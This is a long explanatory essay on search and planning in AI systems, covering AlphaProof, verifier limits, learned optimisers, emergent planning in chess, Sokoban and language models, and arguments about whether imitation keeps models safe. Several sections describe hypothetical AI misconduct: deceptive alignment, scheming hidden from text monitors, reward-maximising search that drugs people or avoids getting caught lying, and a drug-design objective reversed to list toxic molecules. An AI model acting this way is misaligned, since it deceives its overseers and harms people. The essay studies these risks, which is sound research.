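*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) extends this kind of calculation to language models that are allowed to answer the same question many times. It concludes that developers should "overtrain" such models, which means training a smaller model on more data than the standard recipe prescribes. If they follow this advice, a test based on single answers will understate what their models can do.

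### Search around and inside a language model

Programmers can run a search outside a language model or train the model to write out a search in its output. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) tried both in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*. They trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model on text records of board games to list the legal moves, estimate the value of each and predict the next position. In chess, a tree search could therefore use the model instead of a program containing the rules.

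The model's chess rating was 2,923 without the tree search. It rose to 2,988 with 100 simulations per move and to 3,209 with 2,000. Between 100 and 2,000 simulations, each doubling added about 50 points. These ratings are approximate, because Schultz and colleagues tied them to a scale for fast games and their searching program was too slow to play at that speed. In the simpler game Connect Four, 100 simulations added 244 points.

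For the internal version, the model was deliberately taught to search by training it on search trees written out as text. It could then explore several moves, evaluate the results and choose among them in a single response, with no outside program controlling the search. It produced a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time, and its playing strength rose with the amount of text it could write. In one position it first rated a losing move highest, then looked one step further and found the only winning move. So a developer can move a search from readable code into a network's output and still increase the amount of search later.

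### AlphaProof

AlphaProof shows what search can add outside games. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an AlphaZero-like system for proving theorems in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A 3-billion-parameter network suggests next steps and estimates how much of the proof remains. A tree search tries the suggestions, and Lean returns what is left to prove. When a step splits the problem into parts, the search must prove every part.

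DeepMind tested AlphaProof on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for school students, and from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. The budgets below are averages per problem, measured in time on a single Google AI chip.

| Budget and method | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 minutes of tree search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
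| 12 hours of tree search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 days, with retraining on the problem | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 days, with retraining on the problem | 58.3% | 56.1% |

AlphaProof solved roughly 11 more problems in every hundred when its tree search ran 360 times as long. For the larger budgets, it generated variants of the problem it was stuck on, such as simpler or more general versions, and trained its network on them before trying again. Hubert and colleagues say this often solves problems that a larger tree search alone would not. Each tenfold increase in tree search added between four and five percentage points on both the IMO and the Putnam problems. Ten times as much retraining added about four points on the IMO problems but nearly 11 on the Putnam problems. These figures are consistent with the claim but don't settle it, because no tree search in the comparison had a budget of 50 days.

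Training made the search far more efficient. The final network solved about 30% of the old IMO problems with 300 simulations each, and earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with vastly more search. So search can replace training less freely than Jones found in Hex, at least for hard mathematics, because it cannot easily supply ideas that the network never proposes.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, after two or three days of retraining for each. Together with a separate geometry program, it scored 28 out of 42 points, enough for a silver medal. The retraining complicates safety testing, because the network that finds the proof is no longer the one developers tested.

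### When more search stops helping

Lean never accepts an invalid proof, barring bugs in its checker. Most evaluators are less reliable, and this limits what search can add. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a simple hybrid that samples N answers and submits one at random from those a verifier accepts. Let p be the chance that any one answer is right, t the chance that the verifier accepts a right answer and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. An answer is then both right and accepted with probability a = t × p, and accepted at all with probability s = a + f × (1 − p). The system submits a right answer with probability

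(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

As N grows, this rises towards a limit of a/s, the share of accepted answers that are right. For example, a verifier might accept every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, while the model solves an easier problem on 20% of attempts and a harder one on 1%.

| Answers sampled | Easier: at least one is right | Easier: system submits a right one | Harder: at least one is right | Harder: system submits a right one |
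| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 89% | 78% | 10% | 8% |
| 100 | 100% | 83% | 63% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 83% | 100% | 17% |

If the model generates a thousand answers to the harder problem, at least one is almost certainly correct, but most of the answers that pass the check are wrong.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this limit in practice in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had language models write programs until one passed a benchmark's standard tests, then ran those that passed through a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models' programs were more likely to fail the hidden tests. In many cases, a weaker model with unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model.

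Stroebl and colleagues also scored each correct program 1 and subtracted a penalty for each faulty one that passed. The best number of attempts was then often below ten, even though extra attempts carried no penalty. Easy problems tend to produce a passing program early, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where a passing program is more likely to be faulty. When the penalty was large enough, the best number of attempts for some models was zero.

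Repeated attempts are also less independent than they look. Iyengar reports that the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. Ten attempts would solve 96% of the problems if all were equally hard, but the measured success rates imply only 61%, because the model almost never solves about a third of them. Accuracy from choosing the most common answer levels off near 43%, even when the samples include a correct answer for 98% of problems. Adding judges may not help much either, since a third of the wrong answers on a related benchmark fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges.

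Better models make the verifier's job easier in some respects but not all. Stroebl and colleagues found that a smaller share of accepted programs are wrong when a strong model writes them. Iyengar found that a wrong program is more likely to pass if a more capable model wrote it. These results are compatible if strong models make fewer mistakes but more plausible ones.

An unreliable verifier limits both the usefulness and the danger of search. This limit is weakest for harmful tasks where success is easy to check. A program can usually check whether an attempt to break into a computer has worked, so someone searching for an attack may have a better verifier than someone searching for bug-free software.

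Language also offers far more options than a board game. A chess position has about 30 legal moves, which gives 27,000 sequences of three moves. A language model picks each token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, which gives a million billion sequences of three tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, lists Monte Carlo tree search among its unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek hoped to repeat AlphaGo's success by using search results to train the model and its evaluator, then searching again with the improved pair. But the number of possible continuations was too large, and the evaluator that guided each step was hard to train.

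This may reflect how DeepSeek set up the search. *DeepSearch* (2025) describes a method that builds tree search into the training of reasoning models and treats 256 tokens as a single move, so a solution of 16,384 tokens is at most 64 moves deep. Longer moves made the tree narrower and less likely to contain a correct solution. Nie and colleagues found that the set-up also matters in systems where a language model repeatedly improves a program. In one data-science contest, the best run beat 86.6% of human entries when it started from a program split into many functions, compared with 72.7% when it started from a single function. In another, the single function did better, with 75.6% compared with 54.6%. Adding search to a language model can therefore achieve much less than the results from chess suggest, unless engineers find a set-up that suits the task.

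### The mathematics of 2026

In July 2025, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI scored 35 out of 42 at the IMO, enough for gold, according to OpenAI's *first proof submissions*. A post by Asher (2025) on the Lean community's forum says the model used no tools, not even Lean. A year earlier, AlphaProof's silver medal had seemed to favour hand-written search with an exact checker.

Research mathematics followed within about a year. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) contains ten problems that mathematicians contributed from their own research. In June 2026, the best AI system got six or seven of them basically right (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*). In August, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had produced new results on ten open problems, using tokens that would cost roughly $2,000 in total (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased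 Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). In September, an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts generated by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most of the results came from one fixed procedure, which used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computation per result. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in his newsletter, thezvi, that the model mostly received a single prompt for each problem (*New Math from OpenAI*, October 2026).

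Where the order of events is known, the proof usually came before the Lean version. People used Astra to prepare the manuscripts of its ten arguments, and it translated the arguments into Lean afterwards. According to a company statement quoted in the blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, OpenAI's models wrote an existence proof for Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, in ordinary mathematical language on 9 September and finished the Lean version on 16 October. In these cases, Lean can't have guided the original discovery as it guides AlphaProof's tree search.

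Exact checking became more important even as hand-written search became less so. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, with the help of the company's model Claude. The proof takes up about 17 million lines of code in the proof checker Lean, far too many for a person to check, and Lean's developers confirmed it within a day. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts the statistical workings of a language model with the older kind of program that checks proofs, which follows its instructions literally. The check covers only what is in the code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study which found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes did not match the accompanying paper, although the code probably did contain a valid solution.

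These results are strong evidence that a model can reach the highest level in mathematics without a hand-written tree search, but weaker evidence that no explicit optimiser was involved. OpenAI did not publish its prompts for the October results, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and a fixed procedure could include sampling several answers and selecting one. For some of its earlier First Proof answers, OpenAI presented the best of a few attempts, chosen by people. The models also spent hours of computation on each problem, and some of that reasoning may have amounted to a search that nobody programmed.

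This means that leaving out hand-written search won't by itself keep a system's abilities low. Adding search could still increase catastrophic risk, because the same model might solve more problems with a well-designed search around it. Mathematics is unusually favourable to training, since a computer can often check the answers. In areas without good checks, both training and search have less feedback to use.

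### A reversed objective

Search can also make a system more dangerous by making it easy to redirect. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues described a hybrid system for designing medicines. A generator proposed molecules, and learned predictors scored them for usefulness and toxicity. The system normally penalised predicted toxicity, but for a conference on the security risks of new technology, the researchers changed the objective to reward it. Within hours, the system had listed thousands of molecules that the predictors rated as highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons.

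The researchers did not make any of these substances, and turning a prediction into a weapon would take much more work. The predictor probably also overrated some of the unfamiliar candidates, as expected when a search optimises against a learned evaluator. But the list included known weapons, so the predictions were not all mistakes. The researchers had built the toxicity predictor to keep medicines safe, but it helped find toxic molecules once they changed the search to reward toxicity.

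If a system's owner can easily change its objective, so can anyone else who gains access. This is a practical consequence of the retargetability that Turner and Tadepalli studied. A company that can correct a planner's goal in one line of code has a safety advantage over one that must retrain a network, but a thief or dishonest employee could change the same line. People can also redirect a learned model with a prompt or further training, so leaving out the explicit objective doesn't remove the problem. With an explicit objective, the company can at least keep the setting on a separate server, restrict who may edit it and record every change, though these controls stop working once someone has a complete copy of the system.

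## Does search arise inside learned models when nobody programs it?

If training tends to create networks that search without being programmed to, a developer who leaves out the explicit optimiser may still get a hidden one. The developer can't restrict access to that optimiser's objective if nobody has found it.

### Learned optimisers and inner misalignment

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two objectives in a learned optimiser. Programmers choose the first, such as a reward for getting through a maze, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to score well on it. The network uses the second to rank options in its internal search. Nobody sets this second objective directly, because training rewards behaviour without checking which objective produced it. Outer alignment means matching the training objective to what people want, and inner alignment means matching the network's objective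 to the training objective.

Suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching a door, and the doors are the only red objects in its training mazes. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward, however many of these mazes it sees. In a new maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, an agent that learned to look for doors will go to a blue door, but one that learned to look for red things will navigate just as skilfully to a red object. This is more worrying than an agent that gets lost, because the agent is still capable but is pursuing the wrong goal.

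The difference may also stay hidden until a new option appears. A cleaning robot might optimise for the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. This makes it a good cleaner in training, but if it later gets the chance to tip the dust back out, it will do so and sweep again. Hubinger and colleagues are most concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a capable learned optimiser pursues the training objective only because doing so helps it achieve a different objective later. In 2019 they were sure that existing systems did not contain dangerous learned optimisers, but unsure about future ones.

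### Why varied tasks may favour internal search

Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to explain when training would produce a search. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates, so ten bits pick out one candidate in 1,024. Training has P bits to spend. The network will face N kinds of situation, each needing a completely different response. Training can tune the network's responses directly, but it must divide that effort among all N situations. Or it can build a search that contributes x bits in whatever situation comes up. Building such a search costs f(x) bits of training, so the total optimisation applied to each situation is

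(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Under the model's assumptions, training settles on the x that maximises this total. For example, P might be 10,000 and f(x) might be x², a function invented for illustration.

| Kinds of situation (N) | Bits per situation with no internal search | Best x | Training spent on building the search | Bits per situation with the best x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,000 | 5 | 25 | 1,002.5 |
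| 100 | 100 | 50 | 2,500 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |

An internal search is hardly worth having when a network faces ten kinds of situation. When it faces a thousand, the best result comes from devoting all of the training to the search, which makes the network ten times better optimised for each situation than tuning alone could. As Jones suggested for Hex, this is because a search only has to solve the case at hand.

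The assumption that no response carries over from one situation to another is strong, because real networks reuse what they learn. A task with millions of different inputs may therefore behave like one with a much smaller N. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and discuss factors it leaves out. Training tends to find simple solutions, and a general method for solving mazes can be simpler than a list of every turn in one long maze. But a limit on computing time makes ready-made responses more likely. Training also improves a network in small steps, so it may never produce a search procedure that is useless until most of its parts are in place.

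### Supplying the search by hand

One of their suggestions is to program the search, as AlphaZero's designers did, so that training is less likely to create another. Suppose in the model that N is 100 and a situation needs 120 bits. Tuning alone supplies 100, so training has to build some internal search. If programmers add a search worth 50 bits, the total rises to 150, and training no longer has to build one.

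This works because 120 bits are enough. If more optimisation always helped, the programmed search would add 50 bits to every total in the table without changing which x was best. So the proposal works only if the benefits of optimisation level off, at least roughly. That seems plausible for a route-finder but less plausible for a system that manages a company.

Programming the search also gives engineers a separate evaluator to train. Hubinger and colleagues note that engineers can train it to predict the reward accurately, and that training will then correct a bad prediction even if it leads to good behaviour. But in the maze example, an evaluator that scores redness would predict every reward correctly during training. The explicit optimiser would then take the agent to the red object. The original problem would remain, but in a learned score instead of a hidden goal, so engineers would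 at least know where to look for it.

Readers had a similar argument about a design by Yann LeCun, then the head of Meta's AI research, in which a programmed search plans using a learned world model and a largely hand-written cost function. In the comments on the forum post *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, one reader argued that training would be unlikely to produce another optimiser because the whole system is already one. Someone replied that each module might still do its own job better by optimising something. For instance, a world model that has to predict a chess player's moves may need to work out which moves are good.

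Another commenter argued earlier in the thread that designers can build a world model or a value function narrowly enough to keep it to its intended role. A module that takes in a scene and returns one number, with no memory and no influence over which scenes it receives, has little room to pursue anything. This seems a good reason to doubt that such a module would scheme, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would search, since a search can fit inside a single calculation. The modules' roles may also not stay separate if engineers train them all together to produce successful actions. According to the post, the world model may then begin to influence the choice of action as well as predict its results.

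### Look-ahead in a chess network

Researchers can use Leela Chess Zero, an open chess program built like AlphaZero, to test whether a module inside a hybrid learns to look ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off Leela's tree search and studied the network that suggests moves. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate.

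Part of their evidence came from a probe, a small program for detecting information in a network's internal activity. It predicted the destination square of the player's move after next (the rook's square, in the example) with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights.

A probe can read information that the network never uses, so the stronger evidence comes from experiments that interfered with the network. Each experiment changed a detail of the board that altered the best move, then copied the network's internal activity for one square from the changed position into its processing of the original. Doing this for the square where the future move would land had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. For the most influential of the other squares, excluding those with an obvious role, the average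 effect was equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%. The network's choice of a first move therefore depends on information about a later one.

A search compares several lines of play, so looking ahead along one line isn't quite a search. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the chess network compares lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network considers alternative lines and that it processes positions up to seven moves ahead.

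So a programmed search does not always prevent an internal one. But Leela is a special case, because its developers trained the network to match the choices of a tree search. Anything that helped the network anticipate the search's result improved its training score, and looking ahead is an obvious way to do that. Training a module only to predict how a robot's arm will move does not reward planning in this way. The experiments show how Leela's network works out a move, but they don't show that it has a goal, because a network that looked ahead only to imitate a tree search would give the same results.

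An internal search also does not necessarily control what a network does. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) identified the moves that each layer of Leela's network ranked highest. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer ranked the winning move highest but the final output was a different, usually quieter move. Look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles, but the last layers had shifted towards safe play. When the researchers weakened the network's response to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

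Leela's tree search gave the winning move the most visits in 99.4% of the same puzzles. This is further evidence that explicit search can correct a network. It also means that a test of the network alone would miss an ability the network already had.

### Plans in Sokoban

A network that learned the game Sokoban from reward alone gives cleaner evidence that search can arise by itself, because it had no programmed search and no search to imitate. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied this network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid of walls. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

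Researchers could use probes to read from the agent's internal activity which way it would later push each box. These readings formed connected routes that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. Its plans became more accurate when the researchers made it stand still for five steps before acting. During training, the agent began to form reliable plans at about the same time as it began to solve more levels when given extra thinking time.

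Bush and colleagues then wrote new plans into the network. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and changed the network's activity to represent the long one. When they changed the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% after random changes. It pushed a box the long way in 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% after random changes. The plans therefore guide the agent's behaviour, and engineers who can find such a plan can change it.

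Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the method from the weights of a network of the same type. Some parts of the network store a direction of movement for each square. The weights extend a route one square at a time. When a route hits an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases it. If two routes compete, the stronger signal suppresses the weaker. The researchers understood the mechanism well enough that, by strengthening the weights that extend routes, they got a network trained only on 10 × 10 boards to solve a level on a 40 × 40 board.

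The researchers conclude that learned optimisers which act as agents now exist, and that the internal values of the network they studied differ from its reward. The training reward deducted 0.1 for every step, but the network's internal signals did not record the length of a route. It usually took short routes because those were the first to connect a box to a target. The researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two routes, which is a small, harmless case of inner misalignment.

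An optimiser, strictly defined, has an objective represented explicitly inside it, and whether this network has one is debatable. Taufeeque and colleagues say the signals resemble a value function but differ from one in several respects. Any objective the network has concerns only boxes on a grid. Its design also helped search to arise, because repeating calculations several times before each move suits a step-by-step search. Bush and colleagues found planning in a more ordinary network too, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

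### Planning ahead in language models

In work published in 2025 on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers investigated whether the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead, given that language models produce text one token at a time. They gave it the first line of a rhyming couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it. Before the model wrote the second line, its features (patterns of internal activity that go with particular concepts) for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. When the researchers activated the features for "green" or "rabbit" in 25 other poems, the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time.

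Other models plan less. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count something as planning only if an internal representation of a future word both causes that word and shapes the words before it. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an". Of the five Qwen-3 models whose internals they studied, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably wrote "an" in such cases. Even the larger models seldom planned far ahead when completing couplets. A much smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, can complete the carrot couplet by improvising, according to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025).

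*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows how easily one can mistake stored information for a plan. In the largest models of three families, a probe at the end of a poem's first line could predict the coming rhyme. Ma and Rui then replaced the model's activity at that point with activity from a different poem. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme up to 63% of the time. It had almost no effect in the others, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, because those models used the rhyming word in the first line directly when they produced the rhyme.

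Some language models plan, and within the Qwen family planning increases with size, but size alone doesn't explain it. All of these models are weak by the standards of late 2026, so the results probably understate what current models do. The results are very little evidence about the goals that section two described as dangerous, which concern the wider world and persist from one action to the next. A rhyme is a target that lasts for one line. A model could use the same mechanisms to pursue a dangerous goal, but none of these experiments tested whether any model had one.

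### Do general agents need a world model?

A planner needs a world model, so a developer might hope to avoid hidden planning by never building one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that this can't work for sufficiently general agents. Their agent receives a goal made up of as many as n steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let p be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain result. Someone who can only watch which actions the agent chooses for different goals can then estimate p with an error of at most

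√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

In the proof, the agent repeatedly chooses between two goals that it can't pursue together. If a maintenance robot can either repair a machine or fetch an engineer, its choice shows which it is more likely to manage, and enough such choices give an accurate estimate of the probabilities. With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 if the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, and at most 0.0075 if it can handle goals of 10,001 steps. Agents that are good at long tasks must therefore have learned accurately how their environment works, whether or not anyone gave them a world model.

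The theorem covers fully observable environments with a finite number of states. It doesn't apply to agents that optimise only for the immediate result of their next action, which Richens and colleagues proved need no world model. A capable agent can also be ignorant of rare events under the theorem. These might include being switched off, so the theorem doesn't imply that the agent must understand its off switch.

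Richens and colleagues state that the agent need not use this knowledge to plan. The theorem also takes the agent's goals as given, so it can't be used to infer them. But it weakens one argument for leaving out explicit planning, because a general agent will contain the knowledge that a planner needs anyway. In a hybrid with a separate world model, engineers at least know where some of that knowledge is.

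### Reading a search in code, in text and in weights

When the search is in code, engineers can record every candidate it considered and the score of each. AlphaZero's tree shows how often the program tried each move and the average value it found, so anyone can see why it preferred one move to another. The record doesn't explain the values themselves, which come from a network. Readers of LeCun's design disagreed about the same problem. One wrote in a post that explicit planning would make such a system much easier to interpret, because every action could be traced to a prediction that it would lead to a low-cost state. One commenter objected that the prediction is still a mass of numbers produced by training, and another thought that interpreting it might be impossible, but that other designs would be even harder to interpret. Explicit search therefore helps engineers see why a system chose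 an action, but not how it reached the predictions behind that choice.

A search written out in a chain of thought is the easiest to read because it is in ordinary language or something close to it, but the text may not match the model's computation. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. Inside the model, one pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. This is only indirect evidence about reasoning that a model writes before it answers, because it concerns a single sum and the model gave its explanation afterwards. It does show that a model can learn to explain a task separately from learning to do it.

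Text can also be accurate but incomplete. A reader of the carrot poem sees no sign of the word "rabbit" until the end of the line, though the model has been working towards it from the start. Hanna and Ameisen worry that such unwritten planning could let a model scheme without alerting the people or programs monitoring its text. The amount a model can hide this way is limited, because it can do only a fixed amount of computation for each token. A long calculation has to pass through the text in some form, so a chain of thought probably reveals more about long plans than short ones. Even then, the text is useful only if its words mean what they appear to mean.

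Search in a model's weights is the hardest kind to inspect. The strategies that models learn "arrive inscrutable to us, the model’s developers", according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel of their small Sokoban network by hand and still couldn't interpret 21 of the 96, even though they knew what to look for, because plans in Sokoban are routes on a grid. Nobody has a comparable list of the plans that a general-purpose model might make. An inspector can see a plan where there is none or miss one that exists. A probe alone would make a rhyme that Llama never uses look like a plan, and a network can give a safe final output after its middle layers have computed something more aggressive.

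## Are models that imitate people safer, and does optimisation undo that?

A network that plans inside its weights can have a harmless goal, such as completing a rhyme. Its goal depends on what it learned from, and language models begin by learning to predict text that people wrote. Some researchers think this imitation is the main reason today's models are fairly safe, and they expect further optimisation to gradually undo it.

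### Staying close to the training data

Beren Millidge, in a post for Conjecture, gives a reason to expect imitators to be safer. With enough computing power, a direct optimiser can behave in ways unrelated to its past behaviour, because a longer search may find a better plan of a completely different kind. An amortised system can go only as far as its learned function generalises. If its training data contain almost no dangerous behaviour, a closer approximation to the data should contain almost none either, so extra computation ought to make it safer. The main remaining danger is that the model gives dangerous behaviour a higher probability than the data justify.

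For the same reason, an imitator is limited in what it can do. Suppose someone asks a language model for a textbook from 2100 that explains how to make AI safe. No such book is in the training data, so a perfect predictor would write what people today imagine the book might contain. Millidge concluded that making the predictor more accurate would bring us no closer to the real answer.

Readers of the post raised several objections. One pointed out that almost anything counts as modelling a distribution, so a system that fits the description isn't necessarily benign. An imitator trained on the decisions of a ruthless planner would be ruthless too. Another noted that in reinforcement learning the agent produces its own data by exploring. With enough computation, it will find the same unwanted solutions as a search would, and somebody would have to remove them. A third doubted that developers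 could predict an imitator's behaviour in unfamiliar situations, since the known scaling laws describe familiar ones. I think the argument survives these objections in a narrower form, in which the protection comes from having decent examples to imitate and amortisation only preserves it.

A hybrid that searches among an imitator's suggestions keeps some of this protection. If a program draws n independent answers from the imitator and returns one of them, any particular answer is at most n times as likely as it was without the search. So an answer that the model gives once in a billion attempts will come up at most once in a million when the program chooses from 1,000, however highly the evaluator rates it. The limit is much looser for searches that build on their own results. If a program picks from 1,000 candidates ten times in a row, and each choice affects the next set of candidates,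 a particular sequence of choices can become up to 1,000^10 (or 10^30) times as likely. A planner that generates its candidates without any learned model of human behaviour has no limit of this kind.

Millidge also predicted, with considerable uncertainty, that advanced AI would consist of hybrids that are mostly amortised, because running a trained function takes much less compute than searching. People seem to work similarly, acting out of habit most of the time and planning deliberately when a problem is new and they have the energy. The prediction has held up fairly well for the models that did mathematics in 2026, although their long reasoning may have included a good deal of direct optimisation.

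### Why Byrnes expects ruthlessness

Steven Byrnes accepts that imitation makes current language models fairly safe, but expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to be ruthless by default. His argument, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), starts with an AI that could invent new sciences, or found and run innovative companies for years. An AI acting at random would practically never achieve these things, so there must be some reason why this one finds the right actions.

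Byrnes thinks only two explanations of an AI's competent behaviour work in practice. The AI may have learned to do what a skilled person would do in the same situation, or it may search for actions that bring about certain outcomes, as planners and many reinforcement learning agents do. Byrnes calls the second consequentialism.

Such a search will use any means that raises its score unless somebody prevents it. If it is rewarded for making a person happy, it will make that happiness as certain as possible, perhaps by drugging them, and if it is penalised for lying, it will avoid getting caught. Byrnes doesn't mind this in a program that plays chess or designs chips, but knows of no reliable way to prevent it in a system that acts freely in the world.

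The last step in Byrnes's argument is that superintelligence needs this kind of search. If language models keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, he expects them to fall short and developers to turn to another method that relies on search. If language models do reach superintelligence, he expects it to be because developers added so much optimisation for outcomes that the imitation no longer matters. He argues that either route leads to a ruthless AI unless someone first invents a way to avoid it.

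To explain why imitation isn't enough, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. He asks whether they could build something comparable to human science, which people developed from nothing. The models would have to decide which new ideas to keep. Their mistakes would build on each other if they kept whatever seemed right. They could instead keep what worked, but after enough centuries this selection by results would outweigh everything they had learned from people.

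The claim about ruthless search seems right for a hand-written optimiser, which compares plans only by their scores. But imitation and search may not be the only explanations, and they may not exclude each other. A system might search hard for ways to achieve aims it learned from people.

### Could the aims stay human?

People are a counterexample, since they pursue outcomes well enough to have built civilisation and most of them aren't ruthless. Byrnes replies that evolution gave people social instincts, which work like a special reward function, and that nobody yet knows how to write such a function for an AI.

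Several commenters thought that imitating people might give a system the roughly human aims that evolution gave us, and that the system could keep those aims as it became better at achieving outcomes. An ambitious scientist, for example, can work hard towards a discovery without being willing to kill for it. One commenter thought this outcome more likely than not if developers keep up character training, which teaches a model to behave as a particular kind of person. Byrnes objected that endless learning from results would dilute the original character. The commenter replied that developers could continue character training as the system learned, keeping it at a fixed share of the training, such as 5%. That answers the objection about dilution, but nobody knows whether 5% or any other fixed share would be enough.

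Another commenter argued that honesty may be easier. Someone who only pretends to care about friends has to keep two stories straight and will probably be found out, and developers can watch an AI far more closely than friends watch each other. Byrnes thinks people find lying tiring for emotional reasons, since keeping two stories apart is easy. People do it whenever they discuss a television character and the actor in the same conversation. If inspection did reveal scheming, training the model against those findings might only teach it to hide its thoughts.

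*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* starts from a different premise than Byrnes but reaches a similar conclusion. It assumes that training selects one of the many characters, or personas, that a language model can imitate. The data contain no real superintelligence with good values, so a model trained far beyond human ability would have to extrapolate how its character would think. That could easily go wrong, because practising mathematics and programming is unlike the way people grow up. One commenter replied that nothing special has to happen when a model passes human ability, and that the motives strengthened by earlier training would probably persist. Another noted that people who made themselves far more intelligent would have no example to follow either.

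One of Byrnes's readers suggested a hybrid as a solution. Developers would train a system to perceive and predict the world, discard the part that learned to act, and use classical algorithms to plan. They could then test each plan in the world model and reject any that hurt people. Byrnes asked how anyone would recognise a harmful plan. A world model as rich as a person's might contain ten million unlabelled concepts and change several times a second as it learned. As with AlphaZero, being able to read the search would not help people interpret the predictions it relied on.

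### What the mathematics of 2026 does to the argument

Language models have solved famous problems that people couldn't, such as the Riemann hypothesis, which is surprising if imitation can't take a model far beyond what people have written. How this affects Byrnes's argument depends on where the ability came from.

Developers train current models in stages. Pretraining, which comes first and teaches the model to predict text, is the part that imitates people. Later stages include reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers to problems in mathematics or code. In an earlier essay, *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes gave partly invented figures for a model's chance of writing a difficult proof:

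| Stage | Chance of a correct proof |
| --- | --- |
| Before any training | 1 in 10^50 |
| After pretraining | 0.1% |
| After training on human or AI feedback | 1% |
| After training on checked answers | 30% |

Counted in bits, where each bit doubles the chance of success, pretraining by imitation supplies about 156 of the 164 bits between the first row and the last. *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR* lists findings consistent with this, such as that reinforcement learning on checked answers leaves about 80% of a model's weights unchanged, compared with about 20% for ordinary training on examples. But bits are a poor guide to safety, because a few of them can make a rare fault common. If a pretrained model cheats on one task in a thousand and later training raises this to 30%, that increase is also only about eight bits.

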